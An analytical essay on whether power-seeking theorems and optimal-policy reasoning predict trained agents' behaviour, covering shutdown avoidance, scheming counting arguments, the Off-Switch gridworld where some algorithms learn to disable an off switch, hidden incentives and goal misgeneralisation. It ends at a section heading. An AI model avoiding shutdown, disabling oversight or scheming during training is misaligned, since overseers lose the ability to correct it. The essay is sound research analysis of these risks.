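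Suppose a robot can go left to a dock, where it shuts down permanently, or right to a junction, from which it can go to a kitchen or a garden and stay there. The robot is patient, so only the reward of its final location matters. If the rewards of the dock, kitchen and garden are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the best location is to the right with probability 2/3.

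The same fraction follows from the symmetry argument by counting. Any three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to the three locations in six ways. Left is optimal in the two where the dock gets the largest reward. In each of these, swapping the dock's reward with either the kitchen's or the garden's makes right optimal, which gives the other four assignments.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its rearrangements. Turner and colleagues count a behaviour as optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the alternative. They prove that, under some conditions on the environment, action A is optimal in this sense over action B when A's options contain a copy of B's. A's options contain a copy of B's if relabelling the states would turn B's options into part of A's.

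The theorem needs less symmetry if the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because then only the states where it can end up matter. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, while an agent that keeps running can usually end up in many other states. The optimal policy therefore avoids shutdown for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, a ghost on the left may end the game at once, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible final states. Most reward functions over the game's states make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring.

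The tendency depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is 0, only the reward of the robot's next state matters, and that state is either the dock or the junction. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so going right is optimal only half the time.

Optimal policies do not always lead to the state with more power. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. With uniformly random rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because going through the higher-power state is usually a detour.

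### Whether real rewards are spread evenly

Nobody disputes the proof, but applying it to a trained robot requires further assumptions. One is that the robot's reward is like a random draw from the orbit.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count gives every rearrangement equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. Suppose engineers want the robot to dock when it has finished its work, and they give the dock the highest reward in nine projects out of ten. Left is then optimal in those nine. Four of the six rearrangements still make right optimal, but engineers rarely choose those four. Turner and colleagues reply that designers do try to specify good rewards but may find it hard to pick ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorem gives no evidence for this claim about designers.

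The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. If the model counted the kitchen and the garden as one outcome, going right would be optimal only half the time. If the robot could shut down in any of four docking bays and the model counted each bay separately, four of the six outcomes would lie to the left, and going left would be optimal two-thirds of the time. A modeller may have good reasons for a particular division, such as knowing which states the reward code can distinguish. But these reasons come from the environment and the code, so a claim about "most reward functions" in the real world needs a defence of the division as well as a proof.

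### Whether training reaches the optimum

An optimal agent can use every option in its environment, but a learner can use only those it has found. An appendix by Turner and colleagues uses an environment with 10^(10^10) actions to show how much this can matter. Half the actions lead to room L and half to room R. In L, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In R, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth.

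An optimal agent can reach three end states from room R and two from room L, so it has more power in R for most reward functions. A learner that tries actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions in R. In practice it can reach only one end state from R, so it has more power in L. The same obstacle arose in the earlier example of actions A and B, where the learner almost never tried the better action.

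Even a policy that is optimal in training may get its score by pursuing something other than reward, like Turner's agent that heads for red things. Two later papers try to address these problems.

### Replacing optimality with retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure that turns a setting θ, usually a reward function, into an agent with some probability of ending up in each set of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from set A to set B if a rearrangement of θ turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n rearrangements do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A. In the robot example, n is 2 because there is one swap for the kitchen and one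 for the garden.

Because the proof does not require the agent to maximise anything, it covers some odd procedures. One takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. Another ignores the reward and picks an outcome at random, so it usually lands in the larger set because that set is larger. It would be a stretch to say that such a procedure seeks power, so the theorem is better evidence about where agents end up than about what they are trying to get.

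The proof still requires behaviour to change when the reward does. The learner in the example of A and B fails this condition, since it would usually settle on A whether the reward for A was 1 or 10. Turner and Tadepalli give another case from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. If the reward depends only on the last screen, the optimal policy leaves the first room under most reward functions, because far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it. But DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to learn to leave, so no choice of rewards for the items in the game would make it leave.

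Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, is probably retargetable in this game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, because a good algorithm is one that engineers can train for many different tasks. This seems plausible, and engineers can check any given algorithm's retargetability by rearranging the rewards and retraining.

A retargetable agent's tendencies also depend on which rewards we rearrange. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible actions and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If θ assigns a reward to each first action and the agent picks the action with the highest reward, four-fifths of the rearrangements lead to death. If θ assigns rewards to final outcomes, most rearrangements lead to survival, because the player is alive in many more of those outcomes than it is dead. Both results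 follow from the same theorem. To tell which one applies to a trained agent, we need to know whether training makes it respond to actions or to outcomes.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the objection that training shapes an agent's goals. They assume that the agent learns some reward function, not necessarily the one the engineers used, under which its behaviour in training is optimal. The set of all such functions is the training-compatible goal set. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

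Suppose the agent enters a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or carry on. Its training behaviour is compatible with any rewards for states it never visited, so rearranging those rewards gives another compatible goal. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes carrying on better, because the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but the other reward many times. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, or 90% when n = 9, lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

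Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. Rewards must not be negative, the discount rate must be high enough, and the agent must be unable to return to any state from training. With negative rewards, shutdown could be optimal, for example if every further step gave a reward of -1 and shutting down gave 0. If training had included the shutdown state, that state's reward could not be swapped freely in the proof.

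The least plausible assumption seems to be that training is equally likely to pick any goal in the compatible set. The CoinRun agents are evidence against it. When researchers moved the coin, an agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, which is a simple extension of what it had done in training. An agent with random rewards for all the new states would have had no particular reason to go there.

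The theorems are still valid, but Turner, their lead author, came to reject the step that many people took from optimal policies to trained ones. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, published in the same year as the work on retargetability, Turner called any reasoning that assumes agents optimise reward suspect until someone supports it in another way. By March 2024, when the essay "Many arguments for AI x-risk [existential risk] are wrong" came out, Turner no longer regarded results about optimal policies as evidence about real systems.

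### What philosophers dispute

Something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help with most people's goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because trying takes a lot of time and would probably fail. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the case for convergence first needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

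Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are sampled randomly from all possible desires. He calls an option weakly convergent if an agent facing n options has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it. He finds this weak tendency towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's current desires or allow more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival or acquiring resources. For example, stopping to gather resources would delay an agent that only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible.

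The tendency towards more choices matches the theorem about optimal policies, but Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as having power in the ordinary sense. The robot example gives a reason to doubt that they are the same. "Go right and stay in the kitchen" and "go left" each have a one in three chance of being the robot's best plan. Going right is the more likely first step only because two plans begin with it. If the left door led to control of a country and the right door to a choice of two desk jobs, the same count would make the right door the more likely choice. A defender of convergence could reply that controlling a country opens up many further outcomes, which the model should include. The result again depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes.

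Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the argument for catastrophe depends on how much power agents would seek. He writes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could not be caught, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument needs agents that would permanently disempower humanity to get power, and a proof that most optimal agents avoid shutdown is far from showing that. Thorstad also objects that a proof about all reward functions describes what would happen if designers used no judgement.

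Some power-seeking theorems do not rely on counting reward functions, but they face a similar objection. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a universe divided into regions. Their agent gives each region a weight and can use up a unit of order in one region to create a unit in another. If the region where humans live has a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 3, each transfer from the first to the second loses 1 and gains 3, so the agent strips the human region of order. Thorstad replies that designers could give the human region the larger weight, in which case resources would flow towards humans.

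Benson-Tilsen and Soares also argued that human preferences are too complicated for this to help, because even a region that the agent values highly would end up in an extreme state that humans would not want. That is a serious worry, but Thorstad is right that it does not follow from the theorem, which takes the weights as given and so cannot show which values training would produce.

One way to supply the missing evidence is to show that training often produces the wrong goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that this happens in small systems. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that systems trained on most of human knowledge would make mistakes this crude, let alone ones large enough to lead them to disempower humanity.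 When he asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, and gave moral reasons. But GPT-4o is an old model, and an agent could give such reasons in conversation yet act differently when carrying out a task.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence. He notes that Gallow and Thorstad mostly find a lack of support for the claim that agents will seek power, and do not make a comprehensive case against it. His model is a decision tree with a utility for each final outcome, so unlike the theorems for Markov decision processes, it does not assume that the agent adds up discounted rewards. He represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by a probability distribution that stays the same if any two outcomes swap utilities.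 He argues that under this distribution, power is a convergent instrumental goal on several definitions of power.

Tarsney also proves that no such definition can rank every pair of options. In many decisions neither option offers more power than the other, so convergence gives no prediction. He argues that convergence is more useful for predicting agents that have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The robot example suggests why. Suppose a third door led, with no added drawback, to a room from which the robot could reach the dock, the kitchen or the garden. That door would be at least as good as the other two under every reward function, so the comparison would not depend on counting reward functions or assuming how they are distributed. Gaining that much power would probably have drawbacks and might fail, however, so Gallow's point about the drawbacks of pursuit still applies.

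For less extreme cases, the prediction depends on the symmetric distribution over goals. That distribution is a reasonable description of an observer's uncertainty, but it can be used to forecast how often agents will seek power only if their actual goals are distributed the same way.

### Counting arguments about trained networks

Researchers had a closely related dispute in 2024 about scheming, in which a system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith had discussed a counting argument for scheming in 2023. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because most such goals give it a reason to behave well until training ends, but only a few goals match what its designers intended. Schemers' goals therefore far outnumber the intended ones among goals that lead to good behaviour in training, which might make scheming likely.

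Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected, in "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom", that counting arguments would also show that neural networks cannot generalise. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no to 20 inputs and trains on ten of them. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, and only one is entirely correct. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, the network would get half of the new answers right on average. Trained networks regularly do much better on new data, so training is not equally likely to produce every function that fits the training data.

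Critics of this objection, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, replied that the right things to count are parameter settings, because training adjusts those. Far more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. In the example, 90% of the settings that fit the training data might give all ten correct answers, even though these are only one of 1,024 possible sets of answers. By that count, we would expect the network to generalise well. On this view, someone could still make a counting argument for scheming by counting settings instead of goals.

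As with the robot's rewards, we have to decide which possibilities to count and how much weight to give each. Belrose and Pope's example is a good reason not to weight every function equally, but it does not show how much weight training gives to schemers. Counting parameter settings seems closer to how training works. However, nobody can check every setting of a network with billions of parameters to see which ones produce schemers, and training might not be equally likely to reach each setting.

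### What observation would have to add

A power-seeking theorem proves that if engineers were equally likely to choose any rearrangement of the rewards, and training produced optimal or suitably retargetable agents, most of the resulting robots would avoid the dock. Observations of robots could not refute the theorem, but they could show whether its conditions hold.

Researchers could train the robot 100 times on each of the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0. Optimal robots would go right in 400 of the 600 runs. Robots that picked one of the three locations at random would also go right in 400 runs on average, so researchers could not distinguish the two from the total. They could do so by comparing the results for each arrangement, because an optimal robot always goes left when the dock has the highest reward, while a random one does so only a third of the time. To predict how often robots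 will avoid the dock in practice, the researchers would have to weight each arrangement by how often engineers use rewards like it.

Researchers could test the assumption about learned goals by moving trained robots to an unfamiliar building with a shutdown switch and nine rooms that the robots can keep revisiting. If the other conditions hold and training is equally likely to produce any of the compatible goals, at least about 90% of the robots should avoid the switch. A much lower rate would mean that training is more likely to produce some compatible goals than others, or that the robots did not learn goals of this kind.

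## Small environments in which the optimum can be computed

A laptop can calculate the best possible policy for a robot on a small grid. If the grid has eight squares and one bottle, which is either full or empty, the robot can be in at most 16 situations. With four moves in each, a table of 64 numbers can hold the value of every move. A researcher can fill in the table exactly by working backwards from the goal, read off the best move in each situation, and compare it with what a trained robot does.

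Small environments also rule out two common explanations for a failed prediction. A learner with a table entry for every move can represent the best policy, and after millions of steps it will normally have tried every move many times. If it still settles on a different policy, the error is probably elsewhere in the four-step inference from signal to behaviour.

Most of the experiments below date from 2017 to 2023 and used learners far smaller than current systems. They show ways an optimality prediction can fail, but not how often it fails today.

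### When the environment changes the agent's actions

A policy may choose one action while the agent performs another, for example because a motor is damaged or a human supervisor takes over. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out what several algorithms learn in this case. They considered three standard objectives:

- Reward maximisation asks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.
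- Bellman optimality asks for a table in which the value of each action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.
- The policy-value objective asks for a table in which each value assumes that the agent will go on following its current policy, and for a policy that always picks the action with the highest value.

When the agent always performs the action its policy chooses, all three objectives have the same optimal policies. Langlois and Everitt proved that these policies can differ when the environment changes some of the actions. Algorithms are built on different objectives, so the predicted end point depends on the algorithm.

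Sarsa, like Q-learning, keeps a table of values. After each step, both algorithms move the entry for the action just performed towards a target:

reward received + γ × value of the next action.

Q-learning and Sarsa differ in which next action's value they use to update their tables. Q-learning uses the action with the highest value in the table. Sarsa uses the policy's next action, but this is ambiguous if the environment may replace that action. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the policy, whether or not the agent performs it, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent performs. Evolution strategies make small random changes to the whole policy, run each version from start to finish several times, and move towards the versions with the highest total reward, without keeping a table of values.

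The Whisky-Gold task, introduced in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), distinguishes between these algorithms. An agent has to cross a grid to reach gold, and a bottle of whisky stands on the direct path. Walking over the bottle earns a small reward, but from then on the environment replaces most of the agent's moves with random ones.

Suppose the gold is worth 50 points, the whisky is worth 5 and each step subtracts 1. Suppose also that the direct path takes four steps and the path around the whisky takes six. The optimum is to go around, which earns 50 − 6 = 44. The direct path would earn 50 + 5 − 4 = 51 if the agent could still move as it chose after drinking the whisky, but the drunk agent moves erratically and usually fails to reach the gold. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the task, puts the actual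 return of the direct path at about 1.

Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid. After the agent drinks, the environment replaces 90% of its moves, and only a tenth of the replacements go right, towards the gold. An agent that always chooses to move right therefore does so 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the time.

To see how this affects the targets, suppose the table gives a value of 48 to moving right after drinking and −20 to every other move. Q-learning uses 48, because it is the highest value. Virtual Sarsa also uses 48, apart from occasional exploratory choices, because the policy chooses right. Empirical Sarsa uses the moves that the agent makes, so its average is

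0.19 × 48 + 0.81 × (−20) ≈ −7.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa therefore overvalue the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa learns to avoid it. Evolution strategies should also avoid it, because policies that go around it get more total reward.

Off-Switch, another task from Leike and colleagues, reverses which behaviour the designer wants. A supervisor stops the agent on its way to the goal in half of all attempts, unless the agent first detours to press a button that disables the off switch. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives a return of 42 for an uninterrupted direct route and 38 for the detour. If an interrupted agent loses 1 per step for 100 steps, the direct route earns (42 − 100)/2 = −29 on average, so an agent that maximises reward disables the switch. An algorithm that ignores interruptions compares 42 with 38 and takes the direct route, leaving the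 switch enabled.

The results matched these predictions:

| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | No | Yes |

The table uses the figure of 100 million training steps from the paper's main text, but the appendix gives 10 million. The appendix also reports that all 10 runs of each algorithm ended with the same behaviour, although the plots cover 15 runs. Some Virtual Sarsa runs switched between strategies in Off-Switch, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

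A designer would want an agent that avoids the whisky and leaves the switch alone, but none of the four algorithms did both. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning could do both if the training code in Whisky-Gold recorded the move the agent chose instead of the move it made. The staggering would then be part of how the environment responds to the chosen move, so Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. This changes the predicted end point without changing the reward.

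Leike and colleagues had already found that Q-learning and Sarsa behave differently when the environment changes the policy. They suggested this was because Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it follows, whereas Q-learning is off-policy and learns the value of a different one. Virtual Sarsa refutes this explanation, because it is on-policy but ends up behaving like Q-learning. Comparing only Q-learning and Sarsa could not have revealed the mistake, because Sarsa was both the on-policy algorithm and the one that took changes to its actions into account.

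Langlois and Everitt also predicted that Empirical Sarsa allows for changes to future actions but ignores changes to the current one. They tested this with a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, in an environment that tended to perform whichever actions the policy gave a low probability. The best policy mostly chooses the worst action and gets an average reward of about 0.57. Evolution strategies came close, with 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the action with a reward of 1 and averaged −0.46. As predicted, Empirical Sarsa behaved like Q-learning here, although it had behaved like evolution strategies in the two grid tasks.

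REINFORCE, the method from the example with actions A and B, earned −0.54 in this test. It split its choices almost evenly between the two better actions, which none of the other algorithms did. Langlois and Everitt did not predict where REINFORCE would end up and left that question to future work.

In another task, a supervisor could override the agent. The four algorithms had the same rewards but learned three different policies between them. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its runs.

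These results are strong evidence against the assumption that reinforcement learning always leads to reward-maximising behaviour. They also show that a narrower kind of prediction can succeed, in which researchers use the algorithm's update rule to work out where its updates stop. The two kinds of prediction agree in an ordinary Markov decision process, so the difference matters only when something can alter the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt found an environment in which the equations for Empirical Sarsa have no solution, so even the narrower kind of prediction is not always possible.

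### Incentives that training can hide

A news site can predict clicks more accurately by modeling its users better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. If accuracy is the only objective, both count as success. But an algorithm that never connects its recommendations with later changes in the audience may not learn to drive anyone away. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden when a learner does not act on it. They built simple environments to check which training methods keep such incentives hidden.

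In one environment, an agent repeatedly cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both its current action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount rate to 0, so only the current reward counted. Defecting is optimal under this objective, and agents trained with REINFORCE almost always defected.

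Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning settings such as the learning rate. It trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The rewards and the discount rate stayed the same, but with large populations and frequent replacement, the agents often learned to cooperate. One reason is that replacement occurs over a longer period than a single update. An agent that has been cooperating for a while earns 0 and one that has been defecting earns −1/2, so cooperators are less likely to be replaced.

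To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over several rounds. Agents again learned to cooperate, but only if the outer loop counted the reward from more than one round.

Population-based training sometimes led to cooperation even when it replaced learners after every round, so the longer period cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training also exploits a correlation, since an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too. Their experiments with Q-learning and no outer loop showed that this correlation can matter. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −1/2. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous action mostly receives the rewards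 for repetition, which are −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues gave the Q-learning agent one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and set its previous action to cooperate. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent then cooperated most of the time, and its estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect.

A similar pattern appeared in a prediction task with two random targets, each best predicted as 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for one target made the other vary less in the next round, and so easier to predict. Ordinary training produced predictions of about 0, while population-based training often produced predictions that sacrificed current accuracy for future accuracy.

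Moving learners between copies of the environment greatly reduced the problem in both tasks, because a learner that made the next round easier would not be there to benefit. This did not work on a simulated news site, where recommendations changed both the users' interests and how often they returned. Population-based training made the simulated recommender more accurate, but it also changed the audience faster and users' interests more. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%.

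An analyst who considered only the reward and the discount rate would have correctly predicted defection under ordinary training, but could easily have been wrong once engineers added a tuning method. To predict what training produces, the analyst has to account for every part of the procedure that selects between policies.

### Environments that respond to the policy

Human drivers sometimes cut in front of self-driving cars because they expect the cars to be cautious. If a car drove aggressively on one randomly chosen day, other drivers would still expect caution, so that test would not show what happens when drivers know the car is aggressive. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners in environments like this one, where outcomes depend on the agent's policy as well as its action.

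Their main example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box or take both the closed box and an open one. The open box always contains 5. A predictor puts 10 in the closed box with probability p, where p is the probability that the agent's policy takes only the closed box. On average, taking one box earns 10p and taking both earns 10p + 5. Taking both is always better by 5 for a given policy. But the average reward of the policy is

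p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when p is 1. The optimal policy is therefore always to take one box, for a reward of 10.

A learner that estimates a value for each action, instead of comparing policies in this way, finds that taking both boxes earns more whatever its current policy. It therefore takes both more often, and the predictor leaves the closed box empty more often. If the learner settles on a policy, it takes both boxes and earns 5.

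Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available given that the agent has that policy. A learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if its value estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, and if it increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. The theorem covers Q-learning and Sarsa with enough exploration, if small changes in the policy have only small effects on the environment.

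Too little exploration could help in Newcomb's problem. A learner that stopped taking both boxes early enough might never accurately estimate the value of that action, and the theorem would not rule out its settling on one box. In the example of actions A and B, by contrast, too little exploration kept the learner from reaching the optimum.

A trained agent may fail to reach a policy even when it is both optimal and ratifiable. In the Death in Damascus problem, an agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death chooses a city using the same probabilities as the agent's policy. Surviving is worth 10, dying in Damascus is worth 0, and in one version dying in Aleppo is worth 5. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability a, the average rewards are 10a for Damascus and 10 − 5a for Aleppo. These are equal when a is 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and also the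 optimal one.

A learner that almost always takes the action with the highest estimate cannot settle on this policy, because it never mixes two actions in these proportions. A softmax learner can, since it chooses actions with higher estimates more often, and its temperature setting determines how strongly it favours them. Bell and colleagues lowered the temperature at many different rates and simulated at least 20,000 runs for each. The learners reliably reached the optimal policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, but often failed if it fell faster. Whether the optimum predicts the learner's behaviour here therefore depends on how fast the temperature falls, which affects neither the rewards nor the optimum.

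Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each equally often, and proved that softmax learners almost surely never settle on it. Near an even mixture, a learner's updates tend to push it away. Bell and colleagues suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's policy, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −10. Their plotted runs support this, but they have not proved it. Similar cycles can occur in games between several learners.

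These failures come from learning a value for each action. Earlier studies that Bell and colleagues discuss found that learners that assign values to whole policies usually converge to the best policy among those they consider. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' work as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It implements an agent for simple problems of this kind that plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward among the possibilities it considers.

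### When the supposed optimum is not the best policy

Even in a simple environment, researchers may have only a guess about the optimum. Biologists have long studied how an animal should move to find scattered food it cannot see from a distance. One popular answer is a Lévy walk, which mixes many short straight stretches with a few very long ones. The strongest candidate researchers had found was a bi-exponential walk, which combines stretches of two typical lengths.

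Each answer is the best strategy within one family, so a strategy outside both families might do better. Muñoz-Gil, López-Incera and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned*, tested this by training agents that could use any distribution of lengths. After each unit of distance, an agent either continued straight or turned in a random direction. Its only input was the distance it had travelled since its last turn or find. At first it turned 1% of the time, which gives straight stretches of 100 units on average.

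The agents searched for 100 randomly placed targets in a square with sides of 100 units. An agent detected a target when it came within half a unit, and earned a reward of 1. It then resumed its search a fixed distance from the target, which stayed in place and could be collected again. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues varied this distance to create different environments and trained 10 agents in each.

In all but one of the environments, the best of the 10 agents found targets at a higher rate than the best known strategy. When the restart distance was 0.6, for example, the best agent was 2% more efficient than the best bi-exponential walk, while the best Lévy walk was 15% less efficient. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues averaged each agent's efficiency over 200 million steps, which left very little of the measurement noise that can exaggerate an advantage when the best of 10 agents is picked.

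In environments with a restart distance of at least 1, the agents were also especially likely to turn after walking exactly that distance, a learned behavior that neither family of strategies includes. An agent that has gone that far without finding anything may have narrowly missed the target it found before, so turning gives it a good chance of finding that target again.

These agents found more food than the best bi-exponential walk, but a biologist who took that walk as the optimum would have classed their behaviour as a departure from it. When a trained system does not match a supposed optimum, it is worth checking which scores better. If the system does, the researcher considered too narrow a set of policies.

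Muñoz-Gil and colleagues proved that the policy with the highest average reward is also the most efficient way to search. They also claim to have proved that learning converges to optimal strategies, but their proof does not guarantee that training finds this policy. For stretches much longer than 100 units, the trained agents still turned 1% of the time, as they had at the start, because such stretches were too rare for them to learn much about. The agents' results show that the older strategies were not optimal, but the strategies the agents learned may not be optimal either.

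### Policies that are equally good in training

A system can reach the optimum in training and still behave unexpectedly elsewhere. CoinRun is a good game for studying this because agents can learn to play it very well. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, reports that agents learn a near-optimal policy for all of its levels if they train on enough levels for long enough.

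*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the coin experiment mentioned earlier. Agents trained with the coin at the end of every level usually ignored it when it was somewhere else. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation because the agents were still good at avoiding obstacles but seemed to be following a goal other than reaching the coin.

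Langosco and colleagues check that an agent has a different goal and is not simply confused by comparing how probable its path is for an agent heading towards some goal and for an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, they could calculate both probabilities. A path to the place where the goal had been during training had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while a path that got stuck because the starting point had moved had a probability of about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun they had to infer the agents' goals from further experiments.

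One such experiment distinguished moving right from moving to the wall at the end of the level. The agents had two parts: an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. An agent that maximised the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall, but the trained agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's own estimates of reward therefore did not predict its behaviour in this situation.

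More varied training can make going to the coin earn more reward than going to the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin in new levels, even though ignoring it in training would have lost them at most 2% of their reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere.

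Small differences in reward were not always enough for agents to learn the better policy. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese was instead placed at random within a small region around the corner, going to the corner no longer always worked in training. But the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

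In another version of the maze, agents were trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. As with Turner's red goal, the training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from something else, such as the network, the learning algorithm or the images.

The learning algorithm can also affect which goal an agent follows in CoinRun. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the agent still did not learn to go for the coin. The paper reports that an agent with a different algorithm, ACE, did learn this. Unlike the standard agent, ACE continued to learn in levels where the coin had moved, although it received no information about reward there. The comparison therefore does not show that ACE would have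 chosen the right goal from the original levels alone.

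## Prediction tasks with a known best predictor

Prediction tasks allow a more direct comparison than CoinRun, where researchers had to infer an agent's goal from its choices. The network outputs a probability, and researchers who wrote the program that generates the data can calculate the best possible probability and measure how far the network's output is from it.

### The best prediction for an unknown coin

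Suppose a program generates coins, each with a chance of heads, θ, chosen at random between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The program tosses each coin 20 times, and before each toss a network predicts the probability of heads from that coin's previous tosses. Training lowers the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual result.

If the chance of heads, given the tosses so far, is p, then a prediction of q has an expected loss of

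−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q equals p. The network never sees θ, but the tosses make some values of θ more likely than others. The probability of a particular sequence with 3 heads and 1 tail is θ³(1 − θ), so after 4 such tosses each possible bias gets a weight in that proportion. Averaging θ with these weights gives

(1/30) ÷ (1/20) = 4/6.

After h heads in n tosses, the same calculation gives (h + 1)/(n + 2). Predicting the observed frequency, 3/4 here, has an expected loss of about 0.654, compared with 0.637 for predicting 4/6.

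This formula describes the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest expected loss when the process generating the data is known. The prior is the distribution of biases before any tosses. It is part of the training program, so nobody can adjust it after seeing the results, as they can with the priors in some Bayesian models of the mind.

Engineers don't build the formula into the network, so training has to find parameters that work for every coin. These parameters stay fixed while the network processes a particular coin's tosses, so it can learn about that coin only from the earlier tosses. Researchers call this in-context learning when a language model learns a task in this way from examples in its prompt.

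### Networks that matched the optimum

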